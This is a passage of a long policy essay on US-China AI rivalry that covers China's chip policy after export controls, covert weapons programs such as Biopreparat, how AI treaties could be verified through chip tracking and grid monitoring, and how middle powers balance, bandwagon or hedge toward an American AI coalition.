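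China has its own offer to other countries. Xi has called for a framework for governing AI among Global South countries and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. China's offer competes with the coalition's offer of benefits but has no condition about democracy. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year before *Machines of Loving Grace*, so China's offer did not begin as a response to Amodei.

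### What followed the export controls

Chinese chip policy shows a much stronger response, though mainly to what the United States did. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, presented to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution traces the policy back to the founding of China's two largest chipmakers in the 1990s and 2000 (Chan, 2026). In 2014, the government set out to make China a world leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030.

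American restrictions then made the effort urgent. The first Trump administration cut off the Chinese company Huawei from its main chip manufacturer, TSMC, and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and more chipmaking tools in October 2022 and again in 2023. Chan says these measures shocked the Chinese government into seeking self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls.

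The order of events helps separate the possible causes:

| Chinese action | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of leading the chip industry by 2030 | 2014 | Neither the AI chip controls nor the entente texts |
| National plan to develop AI and use it throughout the economy | 2017 | Neither |
| Urgent drive for a self-sufficient chip supply chain | From the first Trump administration, and faster after 2022 | Export controls |
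| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Export controls |
| Xi's call to "face up to the gap" in AI | April 2025 | Both |
| State media attacks on Anthropic's strategy | June to September 2026 | Both, but the articles answer the texts directly |
| Agreement on an AI dialogue | September 2026 | Both |

Xi made the remark that Chhabra quotes at a Politburo meeting six months after Amodei's essay. But he was talking about China's shortage of basic theory and key technologies, which the controls, not the essay, had made worse.

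The two causes partly overlap, because denying chips to adversaries is one step of the entente strategy. Washington was already doing this two years before Amodei named the strategy. His essay may have helped Chinese officials see the controls as part of a plan for dominance, but they had already decided they could not rely on American chips.

Analysts disagree about whether the controls have backfired. According to Chan, Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that Beijing's policies also steadily push foreign suppliers out. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Both sets of figures can be right, since Chinese companies can gain market share at home while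 falling further behind Nvidia in total production.

Chan concludes that the controls slow China's AI now but may speed up its chip industry later. Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chips will catch up and points out that Beijing was spending heavily on them anyway. A slowdown now matters more if superintelligence is two years away. If it is ten years away, the coalition may have given China the motive and the time to escape its control over chips. Ding expects AI to affect national power slowly, as electricity did over decades, and notes that Amodei's deadline has already moved from 2026–2027 to 2028. A reader objected that Ding barely considers AI that speeds up its own development, which would make electricity a poor comparison.

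### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

The entente strategy assumes that China is trying to build the most powerful AI first. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and they especially prioritize robots. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about achieving AGI.

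Planned spending fits Chan's account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. China also has a new $138 billion national venture fund, but its main targets include robots and other physical uses of AI.

China's habit of releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also fits a strategy of wide adoption. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. A government seeking a decisive advantage would not normally let its companies give their work to the other side. But *2028* says that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

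China's focus on adoption may also be a second choice. Chan attributes it partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so it is hard to know what China would do if it had more chips and capital. Chhabra and *2028* treat adoption as part of the same contest, because a country that uses slightly weaker AI more widely could still gain military and economic power. But China cannot win the race that Katzke and Futerman describe if it uses AI widely and never tries to build a superintelligence.

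If Chan is right, the coalition has more time than it thinks, and the claim that a race is happening anyway is much weaker. The strategy could then help create the race it was meant to win, because it could persuade Beijing that having the most powerful AI matters more than having the most widely used AI. Chinese policy has not clearly changed in that direction. A large state effort to train ever more powerful models as domestic chips became plentiful would be better evidence of such a change than more hostile editorials, though Beijing could keep such an effort secret.

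## Secret programs behind a public commitment

*Covert racing* means secretly continuing a forbidden or disowned program while professing restraint. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was secret but was not covert racing, because the United States had never promised not to build them. A public promise makes secrecy more valuable, because other governments may believe the race is over and slow their own programs.

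A rival could race in secret after either announcement. If the leader threatened a pivotal act, the rival might close its best-known laboratories, say it had given up, and move the researchers somewhere less visible. If the leader announced defenses, the rival might promise to build only defenses too, and use them to hide another program. The leader could cheat in the same ways. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons for about 20 years after publicly renouncing them.

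### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969. In April 1972, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It came into force in March 1975, with the same three governments as its official custodians.

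The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons for decades, and the government greatly enlarged the program after signing the treaty. Leading Soviet biologists had argued that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapons possible. They also wanted money for their field, which had fallen far behind the West. The treaty may have made the weapons more attractive, because if the Americans obeyed it, the Soviet Union would be the only superpower with them.

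In April 1974, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian biotechnology organization. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and ran five major research institutes with military aims, three pilot plants and five factories that could make either civilian products or weapons. Its scientists bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics. The army and other ministries had their own laboratories, and some estimates put the whole program at about 60,000 people.

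Biopreparat's managers used two cover stories. They told outsiders that it made medicines and vaccines, which was partly true. They told many of their own employees that its secret work was to defend the country against foreign biological weapons. Only people with the highest clearances knew the program's real purpose.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the meat story plausible for years. In the early 1990s, American and Russian researchers mapped the cases and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

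Western governments learned the size of the program from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a program ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, confirmed this account after he defected to the United States in 1992. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but Russia still did not open its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

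### Why the treaty failed to stop it

The convention has no inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention also permits protective research, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine. An outsider who learned that a Soviet institute was growing anthrax would still have had to find out how much and why.

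Many Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating and that Nixon's decision was a trick. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass Moscow false information about secret weapons work. Alibek later wrote that he changed his mind only in late 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found nothing in use. Regular inspections could have shown this to Soviet leaders 15 years earlier.

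This probably would not have been enough. The Soviet program also had generals who wanted the weapons and scientists who wanted the money, and neither group needed an American program to justify its work. Still, a sincere American renunciation that Moscow could not verify did little to persuade it to stop. A leader in AI that promised restraint without offering proof could expect the same suspicion.

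### Syria's undeclared chemical weapons

Inspections make cheating harder but not impossible. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supervised their removal, and the last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

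The inspectors then found signs of chemicals and laboratories that Syria had not declared, and the government repeatedly revised its declaration. In April 2017, another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. International investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that the program might have involved more than 100 sites, far more than Assad had declared.

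Syria gave up most of its chemical arsenal, which it would probably not have done without inspectors in the country. But inspectors mostly visited the sites Syria had told them about. Any member of the chemical treaty can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*), but no member has ever used this right.

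### Finding the chips

A secret AI project would need chips, electricity, skilled people and data. New chips are the easiest of these to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. They think inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

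Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Even when investigators know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is. Epoch AI had linked just 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for very large facilities.

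Some of the missing chips are probably in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power has left no public evidence.

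China's total compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gets about 2.8 million by estimating how much compute Chinese users need. The two estimates may cover different dates, but the gap between them is larger than many secret projects would be.

Investigators can find some chips through paperwork. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate, and a secret state project would presumably not publish its purchases.

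### Finding the buildings and the power

AI chips use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, so large data centers need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs disappear as a site gets smaller:

| Size of site | Power for the computers | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large chiller plants | Usually, unless someone has disguised it |
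| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site that fits in a 12-meter container | No |

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals the site, although they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

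*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a state might power a large site without connecting it to the grid. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 32 megawatts three years later.

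*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors ask suppliers of specialized data center equipment for their sales records and check building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. According to the paper, inspectors using these methods would probably still have difficulty detecting a well-guarded site underground or underwater.

The seabed is probably a poor place to hide an AI data center. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Its operators could manage power and cooling but not repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training about every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. The builders would also need cable-laying ships, and other countries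 could track the roughly 60 that exist. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely choose a bunker or a disguised factory.

### Splitting the project into small sites

Developers could avoid building a large facility by training one model at many small sites that exchange results over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if this method keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

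Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic, at least about finding such sites within the United States. He considers groups of 16 H100s, roughly the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. Each group would use about as much electricity as 20 American households, day and night. Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at as many as 4,000 sites, most of them probably drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared the electricity it sent down each line with what its meters recorded, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80 percent.

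A careful cheat would hide each group inside a business that already used at least five times as much power as the group. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough. Training a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations in two years would take about 131 groups. If inspectors visited 5,300 of the 235,000 sites at random during that time, each group would have a 97.7 percent chance of escaping detection, but the chance that all 131 escaped would be only 0.977^131, or about 5 percent. This would require fewer than 3,000 inspections a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency already carries out.

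Smaller projects are harder to catch. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 groups, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one. The limits in proposed AI treaties range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so the number of visits needed depends heavily on the limit governments choose.

Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity meters. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a company that has broken its laws. But a rival government hiding its own project would control the power company, the meters and the site's guards.

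### Finding the people and the data

Defectors exposed Biopreparat, and insiders may be the best hope of exposing a secret AI project. Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find one. He suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, and paying them rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It has given more than $2 billion to people who report financial crimes. He guesses that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch many of them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb.

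Scher nevertheless expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only its chips and data centers take up much physical space. He cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. Researchers need far more computing power, though, to check whether a method still works in a large model.

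Automation will probably make whistleblowers rarer. Pasechnik and Alibek worked for an organization with tens of thousands of employees, any of whom might have talked. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project may need only a few dozen trusted people.

Data offers investigators the fewest clues. A project could copy text from the public internet, as many legitimate organizations do, or have its own AI generate more. A project short of chips might also steal another developer's finished model or train on its answers. The other developer might notice unusual traffic, but would still have to work out who was behind it.

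### How much a state could hide

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has imagined an agreement under which the United States and China develop AI slowly in data centers that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage with the remaining 1.5 percent.

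The group has also published *Plan A*, a post about questions that need more research. A reader's comment on the post quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the agreement. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the AI computing power smuggled into China through 2025. The percentage is small because the group expects the world to have far more chips by the time of the agreement.

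*Plan A* estimates that a project with a tenth of the computing power would take about six times as long to get through an intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. If another tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 1 percent of the power would take 36 times as long. Progress that took six months at full speed would then take 18 years. The paper's 80 percent range for the sixfold estimate is 3.5 to 8 times, which would change the 18 years to between about 6 and 32.

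A hidden tonne of sarin is just as deadly whether it is a country's whole stock or a thousandth of it, but a secret project with 1 percent of the world's chips may achieve little for years. That delay would disappear if the project learned the best methods from legal projects or discovered much better ones itself. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

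### The observability problem

Deterrence by sabotage, as in MAIM, works only if states notice a bid for dominance in time to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why they might not:

- **Misleading signs.** Intelligence agencies may count chips and data centers and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost far less than American ones.
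- **Speed.** A breakthrough could come and go before analysts understood it.
- **Dispersal.** Agencies would have to watch many laboratories, each perhaps working at several sites.
- **Provocation.** A spy who can measure a laboratory's progress can often steal its work too, so the watching itself creates tension.

AI Frontiers describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack it. Or it might not discover a real superintelligence project until too late.

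*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this problem and suggests that AI could help with verification once development becomes less centralized. AI Frontiers objects that AI verification tools do not exist yet and may come too late. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if states can see each other's projects well. They think states probably can now, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. They also note that security must be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival governments look in.

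Hendrycks and Khoja claim that self-directed AI research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which partly answers the worry about speed. That time helps only if spies know where to look. For now, size offers some protection, because a project large enough to win quickly is hard to hide. A major algorithmic discovery could let a project small enough to hide win quickly, and satellites could not detect such a discovery.

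### How the two plans affect hiding

An announced pivotal act gives rivals a strong reason to hide their projects from the leader, which could destroy any it knew about. Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret after Israel bombed Osirak, and a rival in AI could go into hiding before any attack. The secret project could be useful without winning the race, perhaps just by preserving some chips and researchers so that the rival could start again. The leader would expect this, so after destroying the known data centers it would still have to search the rival's whole territory, which would give the rival even more to fear.

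Hiding chips is less useful to a rival if the leader is close to superintelligence. A few thousand concealed chips would not be enough to overtake a leader six months away from it. If the leader's AI could find every chip on Earth, as in the "burn all GPUs" scenario, a bunker might not protect the hidden ones.

A defensive buildup gives rivals less reason to cheat, because they lose less by falling behind. But it also gives every party, including the leader, a cover story. A government using a building full of chips to design weapons could point out that Drexler's contests between attackers and defenders required everyone to design them. It would not need to hide the building or its power supply, so most of the detection methods above would not help. Foreigners could similarly see many of Biopreparat's buildings without knowing what went on inside.

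The difference affects how much a government should trust its own intelligence. Suppose its agencies raise an alarm 80 percent of the time when another state has a secret superintelligence project. They also raise some false alarms when there is no such project. With invented numbers for the rest, the chance that an alarm is correct varies widely:

| Situation | Chance of a secret project before any alarm | Chance of a false alarm if there is none | Chance that an alarm is correct |
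|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 10% | 20% | 31% |
| A pivotal act gives more states a reason to hide | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| A defensive buildup makes innocent work look suspicious | 10% | 60% | 13% |

After a leader announced a pivotal act, most alarms about secret projects would be true, and the leader would have many such projects to deal with. During a defensive buildup, about seven in eight alarms would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage real defenses, but if it learned to ignore them, it would also miss the actual secret project.

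## Whether other states would join the coalition or oppose it

A leader searching for hidden AI projects would need help from other governments, which control many of the ports, factories and intelligence services involved. Its rival would want those governments to refuse. They have three broad choices. *Balancing* means opposing a strong power or coalition, either by allying against it or by building one's own strength. *Bandwagoning* means joining it. *Hedging* means keeping ties to both sides, so that a break with either would not be ruinous.

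### Fear, gain and hopelessness

In the 1970s the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states free to choose usually side with the weaker coalition, because the stronger one is the greater danger. Stephen Walt revised this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against threats rather than power alone. In his theory, the threat a state poses depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. The theory helps explain why the coalitions against Germany in both world wars grew larger than they needed to be to win. Walt surveyed alliances in the Middle East and found far more balancing than bandwagoning. He thought bandwagoning somewhat more likely when a state was weak, had no credible allies, or could see that a war was nearly over.

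Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Walt had studied only states that already faced a serious threat, and had defined bandwagoning as giving in to it. That leaves out states that join the stronger side because they expect to gain. In 1670, for example, Louis XIV of France promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some territory for joining an attack on the Dutch. Bavaria and other middle-sized German states later sided with Napoleon because he enlarged them with territory from their smaller neighbors. Schweller thinks bandwagoning is much more common than Walt found, because balancing is dangerous and takes a lot of resources, while joining the likely winner usually takes few.

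He also warns that force is a poor way to recruit allies, because an unwilling partner will leave at the first opportunity. He believes the coalition that defeated Napoleon would never have formed if Napoleon had not kept attacking his own allies and neutral countries.

A third argument is that states stop balancing against a leader that is too far ahead. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States had such a large lead after the Cold War that other major powers were unlikely to try to match it. Suppose, for illustration, that five states each have 15 units of power. If the leader has 40, any three of them can outweigh it. If it has 70, all five must act together, and the leader can break up the alliance by offering one member a separate deal. If it has 80, they cannot outweigh it, and each does better to negotiate its own terms with the leader.

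A decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, put the leader too far ahead for other states to balance against it. They therefore have to balance before the leader gains that advantage, and they would learn from an announcement that time is running out. Wohlforth's argument also applies better to a leader that mostly leaves other states alone than to one that has promised to destroy something they value. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a state that has them could resist even after the leader gains a decisive advantage.

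### What a pivotal act offers other states

By Walt's measures, a leader that announced a pivotal act would be about as threatening as a state can be. It would expect to have overwhelming power and an irresistible means of attack, and it would have declared its intention to use them. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* explains that a state is less able to project power over longer distances, so distance would normally offer some protection. But an AI that could destroy chips anywhere on Earth would threaten Brazil as much as a neighboring country.

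Other states would also have nothing to join before the act took place, because the leader would carry it out alone. If it prevented a catastrophe, everyone would benefit whether or not they had helped. The leader could promise to spare its supporters' data centers, but the commitment problem would make that promise hard to believe.

Some governments might still not oppose the plan. Most have no project that could produce superintelligence, and some of these might quietly welcome an end to other countries' projects, especially if they thought uncontrolled AI could kill their own people. Others might oppose the plan but leave China to resist it. Their decision would also depend on the method, because a plan to disable a dozen training sites would frighten far fewer countries than one to destroy every GPU, including those used by their hospitals and banks.

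The countries best placed to resist an American pivotal act might be American partners. The Netherlands could slow the project without military force by withholding chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could do so by withholding chips. Either government would have to act before the project had enough chips to finish, and would risk its relations with the United States, which it relies on for protection.

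A coalition that offered shared AI defense could provide immediate benefits, such as repaired software and warnings of attacks. Walt would expect states that feared the leader's intentions to stay away or organize against it. If Schweller is right, many others would probably join for the benefits. He calls joining a strong coalition that defends the existing order "piling on", and thinks it makes the world more stable. He contrasts this with "jackal" bandwagoning, in which smaller powers follow an expanding one to share the spoils, as Italy did when it joined Germany's war against France in 1940.

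The conditions of membership could change that. The entente strategy would isolate countries that refused its terms, and Schweller's warning about unwilling allies applies to any that gave in. The strategy's condition about promoting democracy would appeal least to insecure autocrats. Some of Walt's other critics argue that such rulers choose allies largely to stay in power at home, so they might prefer a supplier that set no conditions about elections.

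### A middle power's choice

Consider a country that is rich enough to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, but not very well. In this example, which uses invented numbers, staying outside the coalition costs the country 30 a year in damage and defense spending. Joining reduces that to 5, but depending on the coalition costs another 10 in fees, lost business for its own companies and policies it would not otherwise have chosen. Joining therefore costs 15 in total, half as much as staying out.

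Now suppose the provider can cut off the service. By the time it does, the country's own specialists will have found other jobs and its networks will rely on the provider's systems, so a cutoff would do 60 in damage, on top of the 10 the country has already given up. If the chance of a cutoff is *q*, the expected loss from joining is 15 + 55*q*. The country should stay out if *q* is above about 27 percent.

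It can also hedge by joining and spending 4 a year to maintain its own defenses. A cutoff would then cause only 30 in damage, and the expected cost of joining would be 19 + 25*q*.

| Chance of a cutoff | Join and rely on the provider | Join and keep a backup | Stay out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 19 | 30 | Rely on the provider |
| 10% | 20.5 | 21.5 | 30 | Rely on the provider |
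| 20% | 26 | 24 | 30 | Keep a backup |
| 40% | 37 | 29 | 30 | Keep a backup |
| 50% | 42.5 | 31.5 | 30 | Stay out |

Hedging is the best choice when the chance of a cutoff is between about 13 and 44 percent. Most governments would have trouble saying where in that range their own risk fell.

The provider may never have to cut anyone off, because the threat could be enough. A country that relies on the provider completely would lose 55 from a cutoff, so it might accept almost any demand that would cause a smaller loss. With a backup, it would lose only 25. Even a government that is sure the service will continue may therefore want a backup, to keep the provider from demanding more.

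Two recent cases give governments reason to think about being cut off. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, and South Korea lost access to Mythos in June 2026. The danger depends on the form of the service. A provider can switch off a model that runs in its own data centers, but it cannot easily take back a model that a country has downloaded or undo repairs that the country has already made to its software.

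### Joining the American coalition

Many governments have had to decide how closely to tie their AI to the United States, though none has had to respond to either plan. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, which combine chips, data center equipment, models, security and applications so that a foreign buyer can get a working system from American companies. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

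Buying an American AI package is partly bandwagoning and partly an ordinary purchase. Walt's study of superpower aid to the Middle East during the Cold War found that economic and military assistance had relatively little effect on alliances by itself, which suggests that Washington should not expect too much loyalty from buyers. AI could be different if a buyer's whole economy came to run on American models, since weapons and loans seldom created that much dependence. But a buyer that foresaw this would have more reason to keep a backup.

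In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centers. By June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI's opportunities, according to IANS' *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, emphasized practical projects and spreading economic benefits. The administration was presenting AI as a source of growth rather than a danger to contain, which made Pax Silica very different from a coalition formed to prevent catastrophe.

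In November 2026, a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to stop the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signers as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) places the agreement in the context of competition with China.

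Fewer governments took part as the subject moved from opportunity to security. Thirty-five endorsed the statement, 24 had joined the coalition and ten signed the declaration. More may sign later. The Netherlands and Taiwan, both important to the supply chain, were not among the ten, though Taiwan's unusual diplomatic status often keeps it out of such agreements.

States can join the same coalition for different reasons. Japan is close to China and has a territorial dispute with it, so by Walt's theory it is balancing against a nearby threat, even though it is joining the stronger side in AI. The Emirates are far from China and face no comparable danger from it. Their May 2025 agreement with Washington to build a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies and chips looks much more like Schweller's bandwagoning for profit.

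India and Singapore are better examples of hedging. India has fought China over their border but also belongs to BRICS, a group of emerging powers that includes China and Russia. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI program switched from a model by the American company Meta to one by China's Alibaba as the basis for a new version of Sea-Lion, its language model for Southeast Asia. The program also had a technical reason to switch, since Alibaba's model handled the region's languages well.

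### Keeping other options open

The European Union is trying to reduce its dependence by building more of its own computing capacity. In February 2025, the European Commission announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These would give European governments and companies somewhere to run AI if an American cloud company withdrew its services. But Europe would still need foreign chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, so the spending is closer to the backup in the example than to balancing against the United States. The Commission also wants jobs and successful European AI companies, and might have spent the money even if it didn't fear a cutoff.

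Chinese companies offer another kind of backup by releasing open-weight models. A user who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides, although the Chinese developer could stop releasing newer versions. In October 2025, Brian Chesky, chief executive of the American company Airbnb, said it relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, and described the model as good, fast and cheap. This was a commercial choice, and if a government adopted Qwen for the same reasons, outsiders could easily think it was hedging between the United States and China.

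The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, 2026, fits these categories less well. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the six government signers. The call stayed open to others, and by the next day *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Both documents list Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies, but only the Canadian one includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

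The signers agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publish non-sensitive evaluation results, and share warnings about serious incidents. The companies promised ways to shut down models they control, even during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement was too weak.

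China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The two governments most likely to be the leader and its main rival thus stayed out of a voluntary agreement with no shared risk limits, which suggests that a binding one would be hard to reach.

The Paris Call isn't an attempt to counter American power, because leading American developers signed it and Britain and Japan also signed the San Francisco Declaration. For countries without leading AI companies, it is mainly a way to influence the rules that American and Chinese developers follow. They had tried this before. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on September 21, leaders from more than 20 countries, not including France, called for stronger human oversight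 of the most advanced systems.

The signers of the Paris text agreed that no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks". A leader that announced a plan to manage them alone through a pivotal act would be contradicting nine governments, some of them close American allies. These governments might object loudly, but the agreement doesn't commit them to do more.

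| Action | Best description | Other motives |
|---|---|---|
| Japan signs the San Francisco Declaration | Balancing against China | Sales of chip materials and equipment |
| The Emirates sign it | Joining for gain | Access to chips and investment |
| India and Singapore sign it while keeping ties to China | Hedging | Trade with both sides |
| The EU pays for its own data centers | Hedging against dependence | Jobs and industrial policy |
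| American companies use Chinese models | None of the three | Price and ease of modification |
| Nine governments sign the Paris Call | Bargaining over shared rules | A safer market for AI products |

Commercial motives explain nearly every action in the table at least as well as strategic ones do, so the record is a poor guide to what the same governments would do if they thought their survival was at stake. The Emirates' interest in American chips, for example, is weak evidence of whether they would support a plan to destroy Chinese ones.

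### Reassurance or encirclement

Beijing could see the coalition's growth very differently. In late November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signers "an exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security. It predicted that excluding China would raise costs and deprive the members' companies of markets. The article may have been written more to discourage new members than out of fear of attack. But it was a response to a supply-chain agreement, which is much less threatening than a joint AI defense would be.

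A fairly loose coalition can look like a plan of attack to the country it surrounds, as it did to many German leaders before 1914. France and Russia allied in 1894, and Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Britain had no firm obligation to fight for either of them, yet these leaders saw a deliberate encirclement. Some of Germany's generals came to prefer an early war because they expected Russia to be much stronger within a few years. Fear of encirclement was only one of several causes of the First World War.

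By Walt's measures, each new member makes the American coalition more threatening to China. The coalition's total power grows, and members such as Japan, South Korea and India bring it closer to Chinese territory. China would also have fewer potential allies, which would give it more reason to rely on weapons or a secret program.

A larger coalition might be harder to use aggressively. Many members trade heavily with China and would not want to help destroy its AI industry, and any of them might leak such a plan. If nine partners each had a veto and an independent 80 percent chance of approving an attack, the chance that all nine would approve is about 13 percent. In practice they would influence one another, so the real figure would be higher.

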